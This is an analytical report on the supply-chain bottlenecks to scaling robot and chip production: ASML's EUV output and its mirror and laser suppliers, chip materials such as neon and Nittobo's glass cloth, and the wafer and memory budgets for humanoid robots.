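Denain and Rivière expect robots to speed up their own production only after the first few waves. The labour figures support this. Building and running factories for 10 million humanoids a year would take 80,000 to 160,000 people, and most of the jobs don't need advanced skills. Companies could hire and train that many people while building the factories, so replacing them with robots would save money but little time. At a billion robots a year, the same ratio implies a workforce of 8 to 16 million, and hiring could seriously limit production.

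Robots could help sooner where workers are already scarce or where work stops at night. Todd suggests using them to build factories around the clock. They might also tend the machines that grind reducer gears, though the gains would be modest if those machines already run day and night.

In Epoch's scenario, the first new Chinese factories would open in late 2028 and most Western ones around 2030. Robots from the Chinese plants could help build more factories during 2029, which would add to output from about 2030. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. At one doubling a year, that would take one to five years after robots became capable enough, and until then human-operated factories would determine how fast the number of robots grew.

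## Supply records: the makers of chipmaking equipment

Even if robots could build 80 fabs at once, those fabs would still need chipmaking machines. A handful of companies make most of these machines. ASML is the most important because every leading-edge fab needs its EUV machines, but they are a small part of chipmakers' equipment spending. ASML sold €3.8 billion of EUV machines in the second quarter of 2026, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the company's call with investors. That was about a tenth of the worldwide equipment sales SEMI reported for the quarter.

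### ASML's output

Nearly all EUV machines in use are "low-NA" models. Numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The newer "high-NA" models print finer patterns, but chipmakers have only begun to use them in production.

| Year | Low-NA machines | High-NA machines | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 | 2 | Sales booked |
| 2025 | 44 | 4 | Sales booked |
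| 2026 | about 65 | not given | Expected shipments |
| 2027 | about 85 | not given | Planned capacity |
| 2028 | about 110 | not given | Capacity under study in July 2026 |

The numbers for 2024 and 2025 come from ASML's *Financial performance*, a chapter of its annual report. ASML sometimes books a sale only after the customer has tested the machine, so these numbers can lag behind shipments. In July, ASML (2026) announced that it would raise low-NA capacity by 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that by October the company did not expect to meet all demand in either year, and that some customers already wanted to order for 2029 and 2030.

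Going from 44 machines in 2025 to 110 in 2028 would mean growth of 36% a year, or a doubling every 2.3 years. The machines are also getting faster. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, the model it is phasing out handles 160 wafers an hour, and its successor handles 230. ASML therefore expects its 2027 shipments to add about 45% more wafer capacity than its 2026 shipments, with only 30% more machines. It also sells upgrades that speed up machines already in fabs.

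Chip output depends on all the machines in use, and that number grows more slowly than yearly shipments. If chipmakers had 300 low-NA machines at the end of 2025, roughly what ASML had sold by then, the planned shipments would bring the total to 365, 450 and then 560 over the next three years, an increase of 22 to 24% a year. That is faster than the 14% a year at which the fab engineer's forecast starts, though some of the new machines will go to makers of memory chips, and newer chips need more EUV steps per wafer. This growth is far too slow for an industry that doubles every year. The first doubling would take 300 new machines, nearly five times what ASML expects to ship in 2026, and the third would take 1,200.

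### Why output did not grow sooner

ASML's past growth is poor evidence of how fast it could grow, because for much of the time customers did not want more machines. The company recorded sales of 53 EUV machines in 2023, more than in 2024 or 2025. Its total sales of lithography machines fell from 449 in 2023 to 327 in 2025.

A lack of money did not limit ASML's production either. In 2025 ASML cut its spending on property, plant and equipment from €2.1 billion to €1.6 billion and returned €8.5 billion to shareholders. Its managers had reason to be careful, because some customers have cut their orders before, and ASML warns investors that such cuts could leave it with too much capacity. But a buyer who had guaranteed orders in 2024 could probably have had more EUV machines by now.

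When demand rose, ASML responded quickly. In January it expected 2026 sales of €34 to 39 billion, and by October it expected €44 to 45 billion, the bottom of the range it had forecast in 2024 for 2030. Some of the increase came from upgrades and more expensive models rather than extra machines.

The planned expansion needs no new cleanrooms. Hsiao (2026), in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint*, reported that ASML would raise output by about 30% in each of two years in its existing buildings, and that it planned to raise prices. ASML's managers told investors that they had the space and that the open question was how fast they and their suppliers could work. The space will eventually run out, and ASML began building a second campus in Eindhoven in September 2026. If the campus takes the two years or more that Denain and Rivière consider typical of a Western factory,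 it can't add much before late 2028.

### Mirrors, lasers and stages

ASML says it buys about 80% of the materials and parts for its machines from other companies. It has 5,100 suppliers, and some key components each come from a single supplier.

The most important of these suppliers is Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany, which makes all of ASML's optics. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machines have to use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects about 70% of the light that reaches it, so about 3% is left after ten reflections. If the coating on every mirror were slightly worse, much less light would get through, and a chipmaker would get fewer wafers an hour.

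To make a mirror, Zeiss starts with a block of glassy material that hardly expands when heated. Technicians grind and polish it, measure the surface, and use an ion beam to remove material from the high spots, a few atoms' depth at a time. They measure and correct again until the shape is right, then coat the mirror with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometers thick. As with machine tools, accuracy depends more on measurement than on the machine that removes the material. A company that wants to make more mirrors therefore needs more measuring machines as well as more polishing machines, and neither is sold as a standard product.

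A carbon dioxide laser made by TRUMPF, another German company, hits about 50,000 droplets of tin a second and turns each into a plasma that gives off EUV light. More laser power means more wafers an hour. In 2025 ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, which should eventually let each machine process more wafers with the same number of mirrors. That would help an industry short of mirrors, provided the mirrors can withstand the extra heat.

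The stages are the tables that carry the wafer and the patterned mask. Magnets move them at high speed and stop them within about a nanometer of the right place. ASML designs the stages and buys many of the frames, motors and sensors from suppliers. VDL, a Dutch contract manufacturer, makes the module that feeds in the wafers. Many companies can machine a frame or wind a motor, so ASML could probably add suppliers for these parts more easily than for mirrors.

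Zeiss's plans for adding mirror capacity are mostly private. The best general estimate of how long it would take is the two to three years that 俊熹 gives for makers of high-precision parts. A supplier can also fall behind by preparing for the wrong demand, as happened with ASML's older "immersion" machines, which print through a film of water and use Zeiss lenses. In 2025 ASML told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer of these machines than customers turned out to want. Output was low in the first half of 2026, but ASML expected to catch up in the second half and end the year at about 130 machines, the same as in 2025. The wrong forecast held back output for about six months, even though Zeiss had recently been making enough lenses for 130 machines a year.

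### Etch, deposition and inspection machines

The other nine-tenths of equipment spending goes mostly to markets with several competing companies.

| Equipment | Main makers |
|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML |
| Immersion lithography | ASML, Nikon |
| Etch | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech, ASML |

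Chinese companies also make many of these machines, though not EUV ones. Because there are several makers, one company's caution does not determine the total supply. The machines are also smaller and simpler than an EUV machine, and chipmakers buy them in large numbers, so their makers can expand production in smaller steps.

But competition helps less than it appears to from the table. Some of its headings include narrower markets that one or two companies dominate, such as the type of deposition machine that Lin described. A chipmaker also develops each production step on a particular machine, so switching to a competitor's means spending months on test wafers again. And rival companies often depend on the same parts makers. For example, the Swiss company VAT supplies most of the vacuum valves, so if it can't expand, having more companies assemble etch machines makes little difference.

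A shortage of EUV machines can also cause a shortage of immersion, etch and deposition machines. Chipmakers can print some fine patterns without EUV by using an immersion machine several times for one layer, with extra etching and deposition in between. Makers of memory chips are now replacing these repeated exposures with a single EUV exposure because it costs less. If they had to go back, they would need more of these other machines for each wafer. ASML also plans to raise immersion capacity by 30% in 2027, so it has limited room to meet that extra demand.

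### Waiting for a machine and building one

A delivery lead time runs from the order to the delivery. It includes the time the order spends in the queue, which can be much longer than the time the machine takes to build. The average wait follows from a simple sum:

wait = orders outstanding ÷ yearly output

At the end of 2025 ASML had €38.8 billion of unfilled orders, about €25.5 billion of them for EUV machines. It sold €11.6 billion of EUV machines that year and expects to sell over 45% more in 2026, or about €17 billion. At that rate it would take about 18 months to fill the EUV orders. The fab engineer, summarizing several sources that did not quite agree, gives lead times of 12 to 18 months and assembly times of four to five months, or seven to nine including installation in the fab.

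The queue for ASML's machines can grow without any change in how ASML builds them. ASML (2026) reported that new orders rose from €5.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to €13.2 billion in the fourth. A customer who ordered an EUV machine in December therefore had more orders ahead of it than one who ordered in September, although the machine was no harder to build. Some of the wait is also voluntary, because chipmakers order machines before their fabs are finished.

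Binder counts only the build time. This works for steady growth, because suppliers have already expanded, and for a buyer who can go to the front of the queue, such as a government or a company that pays more. An automated industry might get its first few EUV machines by going to the front of the queue, but other chipmakers would then get theirs later, and the total number of machines would stay the same.

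An EUV machine takes much longer to build than the five weeks Binder assumes for average equipment, but that alone would not prevent fast growth. If everything in the economy took eight months to build, the one-sector equation from Part 3 of Binder's series would give a growth rate of 0.55 a year instead of 0.80, and the economy would still double in 15 months.

When every chipmaker wants to expand at once, the pace depends on how quickly ASML and its suppliers can add capacity, which neither the lead time nor the build time measures. Faster assembly raises output only if assembly space is the limit. At 65 machines a year and five months each, ASML has about 27 machines in assembly at any time. If it had room for only 27, it would have to cut assembly to three months to make 110 a year. But if Zeiss could supply mirrors for only 65 machines a year, the same cut would deliver each machine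 two months earlier without increasing the yearly total.

### A chain of delays, from mirrors to wafers

Suppose chipmakers want more wafers than ASML's planned machines can print. ASML needs more mirrors, and Zeiss needs more polishing and measuring machines to make them. This is how long the first extra wafers would take if AI and robots did nothing to help:

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
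| Add polishing and measuring capacity | 24–36 months | 俊熹's range for precision parts |
| Make the first extra set of mirrors | 6–12 months | Assumption |
| Assemble the EUV machine | 4–5 months | The fab engineer |
| Install it in the fab | 3–4 months | The fab engineer |
| Process the first wafers | 3 months | Industry average |
| Total | 40–60 months | |

These delays add up because each step needs the product of the one before. Zeiss needs its machines before it can polish mirrors, and ASML needs the mirrors to finish an EUV machine. The time assumed for the mirrors is the least well-supported figure, but even if it were zero, the total would still be about three to four years.

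Many other delays can overlap with these. While Zeiss prepares its new machines, ASML can order lasers, build stages and train assembly workers, and the chipmaker can build the fab, which takes three to five years by Intel's figures. If the chipmaker starts at once, the fab and the EUV machines will be ready at about the same time. Waiting until the machines are certain raises the total to between six and ten years. Planning the two together therefore saves three to five years, which is probably more than robots could save on either.

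ASML seems willing to expand before it has the orders to justify it. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors that the company was preparing for 110 machines in 2028 without orders for that many. A small supplier with one product may not be able to afford the same risk. If three companies in the supply chain each wait six months, one after another, to see whether demand will last, the chain takes 18 months longer to expand.

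The extra machines would start to arrive after 40 to 60 months. Later expansions wouldn't each add another delay of that length, because Zeiss could install new polishing machines every year. As with new fabs, though, Zeiss would have to plan for a market 10 to 32 times as large as today's if demand doubled every year.

### What robots and AI could shorten

AI could speed up engineering and planning more than other work. ASML already uses it to work out the best order for production steps and to diagnose faults in customers' machines, but does not say how much time this saves. ASML also reports that engineers with the right expertise are scarce, are rarely found in other industries, and take longer to train as the machines become more complex. Guidance from AI might let new workers do useful assembly work much sooner, even without robots.

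Other steps mix human work with waiting for something physical to happen:

| Step | People's work | Physical limits | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | Fitting, connecting and cleaning parts | Pumping air out, waiting for temperatures to settle | Rough total time, but not how it divides |
| Testing | Setting up tests, interpreting results, making adjustments | Running for weeks to reveal slow faults | ASML can do some final tests at the customer's site to deliver sooner |
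| Mirror making | Handling, choosing the next correction | Speed of polishing and coating, cooling before each measurement | Very little in public |
| Installation | Moving, connecting and aligning modules | Much the same as assembly and testing | About three to four months |

The time saved by replacing shift workers with robots depends on how much of each step is human work. Suppose people assemble EUV machines for 80 hours a week, and robots could work all 168. If the 4.5 months of assembly were all human work, robots working at the same speed would take 2.1 months. If half of that time were waiting, they would take 3.3 months. If ASML's assembly teams already work nights and weekends, robots would have to work faster than people to save any time.

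Building chipmaking equipment may be a poor fit for early robots. ASML made fewer than 50 EUV machines in 2025, and each takes months to assemble from delicate modules. A robot would need dexterity and care, and it would have few machines to practice on.

Measuring machines might be a better target. If Zeiss spends much of its time measuring and correcting mirrors, an AI that predicted the result of each correction more accurately could reduce the number of rounds of measurement and correction. Going from ten rounds to five would nearly double output from the same polishing and measuring machines, if those rounds take up most of the machines' time. The number of rounds Zeiss needs is a trade secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of this saving is still available.

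## Supply records: the makers of chip materials

Even a fully equipped fab uses up wafers, gases and chemicals every day, and its chips need packages before anyone can use them. These materials cost little compared with the chips, but production stops without them, and many come from only a few companies.

| Material | Main suppliers | Time to build a plant | Time to approve a new source |
|---|---|---|---|
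| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu Chemical, SUMCO, GlobalWafers, Siltronic and SK Siltron make over 80% | 2.5 years | 6–12 months |
| Photoresist | Japanese companies, led by JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, make about 90% | 2–3 years | 1–2 years |
| Neon | Two Ukrainian companies made about half before 2022 | 9 months to 2 years | Months |
| Polishing silica | Fuso Chemical leads | 3 years | About a year |
| High-purity quartz | Sibelco and The Quartz Corp mine most of it in one district of North Carolina | Several years for a mine | A year or more |
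| Resin film for packages | Ajinomoto makes over 95% | 2–3 years | 1–2 years |
| Glass cloth for packages | Nittobo makes about 90% | 2 years | About a year |

The building time for wafers comes from a GlobalWafers plant in Texas, and the times for silica and glass cloth come from announced plans. Most of the other times, including all the approval times, are rough estimates because companies rarely publish them.

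Wafer makers melt silicon in quartz crucibles and pull crystals from it. In September 2024 a hurricane stopped the North Carolina quartz mines, but Sibelco restarted production within about two weeks and existing stocks covered the gap. Chipmakers also need polishing silica, which goes into the liquid that flattens a wafer between layers. Japan IR's *Notice Regarding Capital Investment* (2026) describes a ¥40 billion plant that Fuso announced in March 2026. The plant should open in February 2029 and raise the company's capacity by about 20%. If chip output keeps growing by 14% a year, demand for silica will rise by nearly half in three years, so Fuso or its rivals will have to build more.

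The resin film and glass cloth go into the package substrate, the small board that connects a chip to a circuit board. A supplier with nearly the whole market can choose which customers get less than they need. Ajinomoto has reportedly told customers in mainland China that it will cut their film supply by 30% (James, 2026, *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*). China makes less than 5% of the film it needs.

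### How a chipmaker approves a material

Before a chipmaker uses a new material, its engineers check the purity, run test wafers and stress the finished chips to see whether they fail early. Two consecutive passes through a fab take about 24 weeks at the industry's average speed, and a standard 1,000-hour life test adds six weeks. Approving a material used throughout the process would therefore take about seven months even if every test succeeded. If a test fails, the engineers may have to begin another pass.

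Chipmakers seldom change suppliers unless they have to, because a slightly cheaper photoresist isn't worth the risk of ruined wafers. In early 2019, a bad batch of photoresist from a regular supplier ruined so many wafers that TSMC expected to lose about $550 million in revenue that quarter.

Chipmakers can try substitute materials faster in an emergency. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use for etching and cleaning. Within months, Samsung was trying Korean substitutes on some production lines.

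### Neon after the invasion of Ukraine

Older lithography machines, which fabs still use for most layers, print with lasers that run on a gas mixture that is mostly neon. Steelworks produce crude neon as a by-product when they separate air to get oxygen, and specialist companies purify it. CSIS's *Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Impacts Gas Markets Critical to Chip Production* put Ukraine's share of world neon at about 70%, while SPIE's *Supplying noble gases for photonics in war time* gives 50 to 70%. TechCentral's *Neon gas crisis threatens world's chip supplies* (2022) attributes 45 to 54% of chip-grade neon to two Ukrainian companies, Ingas and Cryoin. Chipmakers used about 540 tonnes of neon a year, so these two companies supplied roughly 240 to 290 tonnes a year.

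Cryoin stopped work on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded. By 11 March neither company could produce neon (DeCarlo and Goodman, *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors*, 2022). Prices had risen tenfold by late March (TechNode, *A brief look at China's rare gas market*, 2022). The war also destroyed the steelworks in Mariupol, and in late May Russia restricted its exports of inert gases (AmCham Taiwan, *Will the War in Ukraine Impact Noble Gas Supplies?*, 2022).

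Even so, no major chipmaker is known to have stopped production for lack of neon. Chipmakers had stocks and had been through a smaller crisis before. Neon prices rose 600% in 2014 when Russia seized Crimea, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gas used to make semiconductors threatened by Russian invasion of Ukraine*. Afterwards some chipmakers found other sources, and laser makers developed ways to use less neon and recycle it.

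Stocks last longer than one might expect because they only have to cover the shortfall:

months covered = months of stock ÷ share of demand not supplied

If a fab with three months of neon in stock lost half its supply, it could run for six months. If it also cut its neon use by a quarter, the shortfall would be a quarter of normal demand, and the stock would last a year. Starting neon production elsewhere takes nine months to two years, so stocks and recycling could cover much of the wait.

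Some of the replacement was already under way. A South Korean steelmaker had set up a new neon facility in January 2022, according to RSC Education, and by October the chipmaker SK hynix was buying about 40% of its neon from Korean producers. Chinese producers also increased output. Prices fell steeply in the second half of 2022, so the worst of the shortage lasted well under a year.

In one respect, neon was easier for a new supplier to match than photoresist or glass cloth. Neon is an element, so it is the same from any supplier once the impurities are removed. A rival maker of photoresist or glass cloth has to work out the recipes and production methods.

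### The glass cloth shortage

Nittobo, a Japanese company, makes T-glass, a cloth that expands very little when heated and so keeps the package substrate flat under a large, hot AI chip. Nittobo melts the glass at 1,600 to 1,700°C, draws it into fibres, twists them into yarn and weaves the yarn. Other companies turn the cloth into copper-covered sheets called laminates, which substrate makers use to build their boards.

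Nittobo had expanded its capacity before the shortage. In December 2019 it announced about ¥5 billion of new and enlarged furnaces for its special glasses, citing cloud computing and 5G mobile networks. Together with earlier projects, they would raise capacity by about 70% by autumn 2021. But a fire damaged a Fukushima factory in July 2020, and US-China trade friction also slowed sales growth. With the pandemic hurting all its businesses, Nittobo's operating profit fell by 26.9% that fiscal year, according to Bridge Salon's *Bridge Report* (2021). The demand Nittobo had expected from 5G did not arrive, but the AI boom later made the extra capacity valuable, 小島 (2026) reported in *〈基板向けガラスクロス〉独走する日東紡､当初の5G向け拡大は目算外れるも､生産能力増強がAI需要で大当たり*.

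Wang and Wang report in *T-Glass shortage chokes CoWoS substrate supply, Nittobo delays ramp-up* that the shortage became critical at the end of 2024. Nittobo had decided that year to build more furnaces in Taiwan. In August 2025 Japan's industry ministry approved support for a Fukushima expansion that would roughly triple capacity for the cloth used with the most advanced processors. The ministry will pay up to ¥2.4 billion of the cost, which is about ¥7.2 billion, and deliveries should start in July 2027.

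In November 2025, Taiwan's substrate makers expected T-glass supply in 2026 to fall 10 to 20% short of demand, DIGITIMES reported. Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains* describes price rises of 20 to 30% and laminate delivery times of more than 20 weeks, up from the usual 8 to 10. According to TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B*, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon booked most of Nittobo's premium cloth for 2026, and Apple reportedly sent executives to Japan to negotiate for a share.

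Nittobo also looked for help with weaving. Nan Ya Plastics, a Taiwanese competitor, is due to weave 20% of Nittobo's special cloth by 2027, according to TrendForce. But more looms can't make up for a lack of yarn, and Sean (2026) identifies the yarn furnaces as the slow step in *What Does Nittobo Do?*.

As of December 2026, the shortage continues. In June, Wang (2026) reported that it would probably last through 2027 (*High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*). In August, Nittobo's president, Hisanobu Hayashi, said that tripling capacity by the fiscal year ending in March 2029 would not be enough. In November, Nittobo added ¥20 billion of investment and set a new target of 3.6 times fiscal 2025 capacity by fiscal 2029, according to *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (Li, 2026).

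Even if the July 2027 deliveries arrive on time, substrate makers will have waited about two and a half years since the shortage became critical. The new target means growth of 38% a year, close to the 36% a year that ASML is considering for EUV machines. An industry that doubled every year would need 16 times as much cloth after four years, unless package designers found ways to use less.

Rivals are entering the market. Nippon Electric Glass will start mass-producing glass fibre for AI servers in 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *AI伺服器帶動玻纖需求 日本電氣硝子2027年啟動量產* (2026), and several Taiwanese companies are expanding. But DIGITIMES warns that new cloth capacity is useless until the maker has raised its yield and customers have approved the product. Tom's Hardware found that low yields had kept Taiwan Glass and several Chinese companies from competing seriously.

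### Why suppliers expand late

The market for glass cloth is tiny compared with the chip industry that depends on it. Nittobo's *Consolidated Financial Results for the First Three Months of the Fiscal Year* (2026) reports sales of ¥14.6 billion, or about $92 million, for its electronic materials business from April to June 2026. Chipmakers spent $40.5 billion on equipment in the same three months. The ¥80 billion that Nittobo had committed to semiconductor materials by August is about a twentieth of the cost of one fab, so the chip industry could easily have paid for that investment earlier.

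For the supplier, though, the same investment is a serious gamble. Suppose a furnace costs 100 and would earn 150 over its life if demand lasted, but only 40 if it didn't. If p is the chance that demand lasts, the furnace is worth building when

150p + 40(1 − p) > 100

or when p is above about 55%. A supplier that has just been wrong about 5G might reasonably doubt that the odds are that good. If a customer promised to cover any loss, the supplier could build at any odds, and the customer would pay 60 at worst. A company that would otherwise have to delay AI chips worth many times that amount should accept.

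Until recently, the companies with the most to lose did not deal with Nittobo. It sells to laminate makers, so it heard about AI companies' plans only through substrate and laminate makers. A Nittobo executive told 小島 that the company used to have no direct contact with companies like Nvidia, which has since approached it.

Substrate makers also expanded after a shortage around 2021, and some had idle plants two years later. They are investing heavily again, and Ibiden plans to spend about ¥500 billion over three years, according to Japan IR's *(Progress Disclosure) Notice Regarding Capital Expenditure for High-Performance IC Package Substrates* (2026). Customers now seem more willing to share the risk. Second Order by TKN's *Semiconductors Stack* (2026) cites reports that Nvidia and Tesla will help pay for new substrate lines at Samsung Electro-Mechanics. New lines will still need glass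 cloth, so if a buyer funds only the substrate maker, the new factory may sit idle for lack of cloth.

### Delays that money or testing could shorten

| Stage | Time for glass cloth | What might shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to invest | About 8 months from critical shortage to approved plan | Guaranteed orders |
| Building the plant | About 23 months from approval to first deliveries | Using existing buildings, faster construction |
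| Raising yield | Not public | Better measurement and process control |
| Customer approval | Perhaps a year | Testing at several companies at once |

If Nittobo had started the Fukushima project when the shortage became critical and built it at the same speed, the first cloth would have arrived in late 2026. Starting a year earlier, backed by guaranteed orders, might have prevented much of the shortage.

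Construction can also take less than 23 months. In 2019 Nittobo planned to start its first extra furnaces less than a year after announcing them, because they would go into existing factories. Some were running by March 2021. This approach works only while existing buildings have room. Nittobo also timed one enlargement to coincide with a furnace's scheduled repair, because stopping a hot furnace at any other time would have reduced output.

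Several companies have to approve a new cloth, including the laminate maker, the substrate maker and the chip designer. If these three worked one after another and each took four months, their approvals would take a year. Running some tests in parallel could save several months, at the risk of wasting work if an early test failed. AI could help by predicting which samples will fail, so engineers spend less time on bad ones. The life test would still take 1,000 hours unless chipmakers accepted harsher, shorter tests or weaker evidence.

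The remaining time depends on chemistry and construction. Builders must install a furnace and heat it slowly, and a glassmaker learns a new recipe partly by melting batches and seeing how the fibres behave. Adding engineers or money speeds up these steps less, although separate teams can try different recipes at once.

### What robots would change

Glass furnaces and most gas and chemical plants already run day and night, so they mostly can't get the large gain that Binder gets from staffing factories around the clock. They also need few workers for the amount they produce, so replacing operators would do little to raise output. Robots might help more with weaving and inspecting cloth, but those jobs don't limit production while yarn is short.

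Robots would be more useful for building plants. If they halved the 23 months at Fukushima, the effective lag would fall from about a year to six months, and growth would rise from 0.49 to 0.59 a year in Binder's one-sector equation. Most of that benefit would disappear if suppliers still waited for proof of demand before starting.

An industry without human workers would need robots in these plants to clear blockages, change filters and rebuild worn furnaces, even if the robots added no output. Nittobo had set aside ¥5.9 billion for repairs by June 2026, presumably much of it for furnaces. Automating this work could cause delays, because chipmakers usually require suppliers to report changes to a production process and may retest the material before accepting it.

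## Chip budgets: robots and AI accelerators drawing on the same output

Robots that build fabs and rebuild furnaces need chips, and their main processors would come from the same fabs that make AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models in data centers. A large robot fleet could therefore slow the growth of AI computing until the robots had helped add chip capacity. The size of the effect depends on how much computing each robot needs and whether that computing happens in the robot or in a data center.

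### The chips in a humanoid

Most of a humanoid's chips are ordinary ones that fabs make on older processes, without EUV machines. Each powered joint has a small controller, transistors that switch current through the motor, and a chip that senses the joint's position. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes 7 billion cameras and 31 billion MEMS sensors a year (MEMS sensors are tiny mechanical sensors built into silicon, such as tilt sensors), so ten million robots would hardly affect the supply. Motion controllers are scarcer, and suppliers would have to make nearly three times as many as they do now.

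The main processor, which runs the AI model, needs a leading-edge process. Nvidia sells such a processor, Jetson Thor, and Tesla has designed its own, the AI5, for its cars and its Optimus robot.

| | Jetson Thor (T5000 module) | Tesla AI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | On sale since August 2025 | Mass production planned for 2027 |
| Operations per second | 1,035 trillion at 8-bit precision | 2,000–2,500 trillion, precision not given |
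| Memory | 128 GB | 96 GB |
| Power | Up to 130 watts | Not given |
| Process | 3 or 4 nanometers | 2-nanometer class |

The Thor figures come from Maheshwari (2025), *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*, and Peridio's *NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor*. Thor is made on a 3-nanometer process according to Tom's Hardware, but a 4-nanometer one according to a personal web page, *NVIDIA DRIVE AGX Thor*. The AI5 speed figure comes from HardverFokusz.hu's *Elon Musk bejelentette a Tesla AI5 és AI6 chipeket* (2026), and nobody outside Tesla has tested it.

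Both computers use low-power DRAM, the kind of working memory found in phones. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM in fabs separate from those that make processors, so a robot depends on two chip supplies that can run short independently.

### Wafers for ten million robots

Denain and Rivière consider production of up to ten million humanoids a year plausible for the end of 2030. The number of wafers needed for the robots' processors depends on the area of each chip, which Nvidia has not published. When Nvidia announced Thor in 2022, it said the chip had 77 billion transistors, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Drops DRIVE Atlan SoC, Introduces 2 PFLOPS DRIVE Thor*. Nvidia's data center chips of the same generation have about 130 million transistors per square millimeter. At that density, Thor would measure about 600 mm².

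The number of whole chips on a wafer of diameter d is roughly the wafer's area divided by the chip's area A, minus a correction for incomplete chips around the edge:

πd²/4A − πd/√(2A) = 118 − 27 = 91

Some of the 91 will have defects. Nvidia can sell many of these with the faulty parts switched off, so 70% of the total might be usable, or 64 per wafer. Ten million robots would then need about 156,000 wafers a year, or 13,000 a month. That is slightly more than the output of one fab in TSMC's smallest class.

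The real number may be lower. The Thor that Nvidia announced in 2022 was supposed to have about twice the 8-bit speed of the one it now sells, so the final chip may be smaller than planned. With 400 mm² chips, the robots would need about 100,000 wafers a year.

Chip companies don't publish how many AI accelerators they make, so this estimate assumes 15 million in 2026, each with two chips of 800 mm². A wafer holds about 65 chips of that size, of which 45 might be usable, so the accelerators would take about 667,000 wafers. Ten million robots a year would need 23% as many wafers, or 35% if the true number of accelerators is 10 million and 18% if it is 20 million. Supplying the robots would therefore be a serious but manageable burden on today's output, and a smaller one by 2030 if leading-edge capacity keeps growing.

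### Memory for ten million robots

Estimates of the memory a robot needs differ tenfold. Counterpoint Research puts the average at 19 GB in 2026 and 39 GB in 2030, according to The Korea Daily's *humanoid memory market* (2026). Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects robots to need over 200 GB. The table compares these estimates with world DRAM output of about 45 billion GB a year. The output figure is rough because it comes from a social media post quoted in 凤凰网's *马斯克：为推进Optimus机器人量产，特斯拉AI5芯片内存用量砍半* (2026).

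| Memory per robot | Basis | Share of world output for ten million robots |
|---|---|---|
| 19 GB | Counterpoint's average for 2026 | 0.4% |
| 96 GB | Tesla AI5 | 2.1% |
| 128 GB | Jetson Thor | 2.8% |
| 200 GB | Micron's forecast | 4.4% |

If 15 million accelerators carry 250 GB each, they use 3.75 billion GB, or about 8% of memory output. They take up a much larger share of memory makers' capacity, because their stacked high-bandwidth memory needs roughly three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Servers also need ordinary memory for their other processors.

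Forecasts for 2030 don't support Micron's expectation, reported in TechSpot's *Micron says robots will keep RAM prices high* (2026), that robots will keep memory demand high even if spending on AI falls. Counterpoint forecasts that robots will need 172,000 terabits (21.5 million GB) that year, enough for about 550,000 robots and equal to 0.05% of current memory output. TechSpot gives a range of 250,000 to 1.2 million robots a year for 2030, and even 1.2 million robots with 200 GB each would use only 0.5%. Robots would matter to the memory market only if robot production grew far faster than these forecasters expect.

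### Running robots from data centers

Binder assumes that the AI controlling a robot runs in a data center. The figure of one quadrillion operations a second (1 PFLOP/s) for each robot comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 study of the human brain. Thor can perform about that many on board the robot.

In Binder's calculation, an eight-accelerator server delivers 30 PFLOP/s and costs about $275,000, or $425,000 with its share of the building, cooling, power and networking. Since people work about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, replacing one worker takes an average of 0.23 PFLOP/s. One server can therefore replace about 130 workers, at roughly $3,300 each. If AI needed ten times as much computing, the cost would be $33,000 per worker, and at 1,000 times it would be $3.3 million.

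The next table gives the totals for ten million robots that work around the clock. One server can run 30 robots if each needs 1 PFLOP/s. Binder's server uses Nvidia H100 accelerators, which have one large chip each, so a wafer yields enough chips for about 45 accelerators. The last column uses Binder's assumption that a robot costs $30,000 and does $260,000 of work a year.

| Computing per robot | Wafers needed | Compared with 2026 accelerator production | Computing cost per robot | Time to repay robot and computing |
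|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 PFLOP/s | 59,000 | 9% | $14,000 | 2 months |
| 10 PFLOP/s | 590,000 | 89% | $140,000 | 8 months |
| 1,000 PFLOP/s | 59 million | 89 times | $14 million | 55 years |

At 1 PFLOP/s, data centers would need little more than a third as many wafers as on-board computers. An H100 does 3.6 times as much computing as Thor with a chip only about a third larger, mainly because it doesn't have to run on a battery. Many robots can also share one copy of a model, which cuts the memory needed to about 21 GB per robot.

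Sharing also helps with memory bandwidth, the speed at which a processor can read its memory. Thor reads 273 GB a second, so it would need nearly half a second to read all 128 GB. A robot that has to choose a new movement ten times a second can read only about 27 GB of its model each time. A data center can read the model once to answer many robots.

Robots can't move all their computing to a data center, because a dropped connection could make them fall. They would keep a smaller processor for balance and reflexes. If each of these processors measured 100 mm², ten million would take fewer than 20,000 wafers, possibly on an older process.

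If each robot needs 10 PFLOP/s, an on-board computer is impractical, because ten Thors would draw 1,300 watts, more than the 1,000 watts Binder allows for the whole robot. Data centers could supply the computing, but the robots' chips would use nearly as many wafers as all AI accelerators made in 2026. At 1,000 PFLOP/s, ten million robots would need about 4,000 gigawatts, more than the world's average electricity use. Until AI became more efficient, nobody would build such a fleet, and people would go on doing most physical work.

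### The memory shortage

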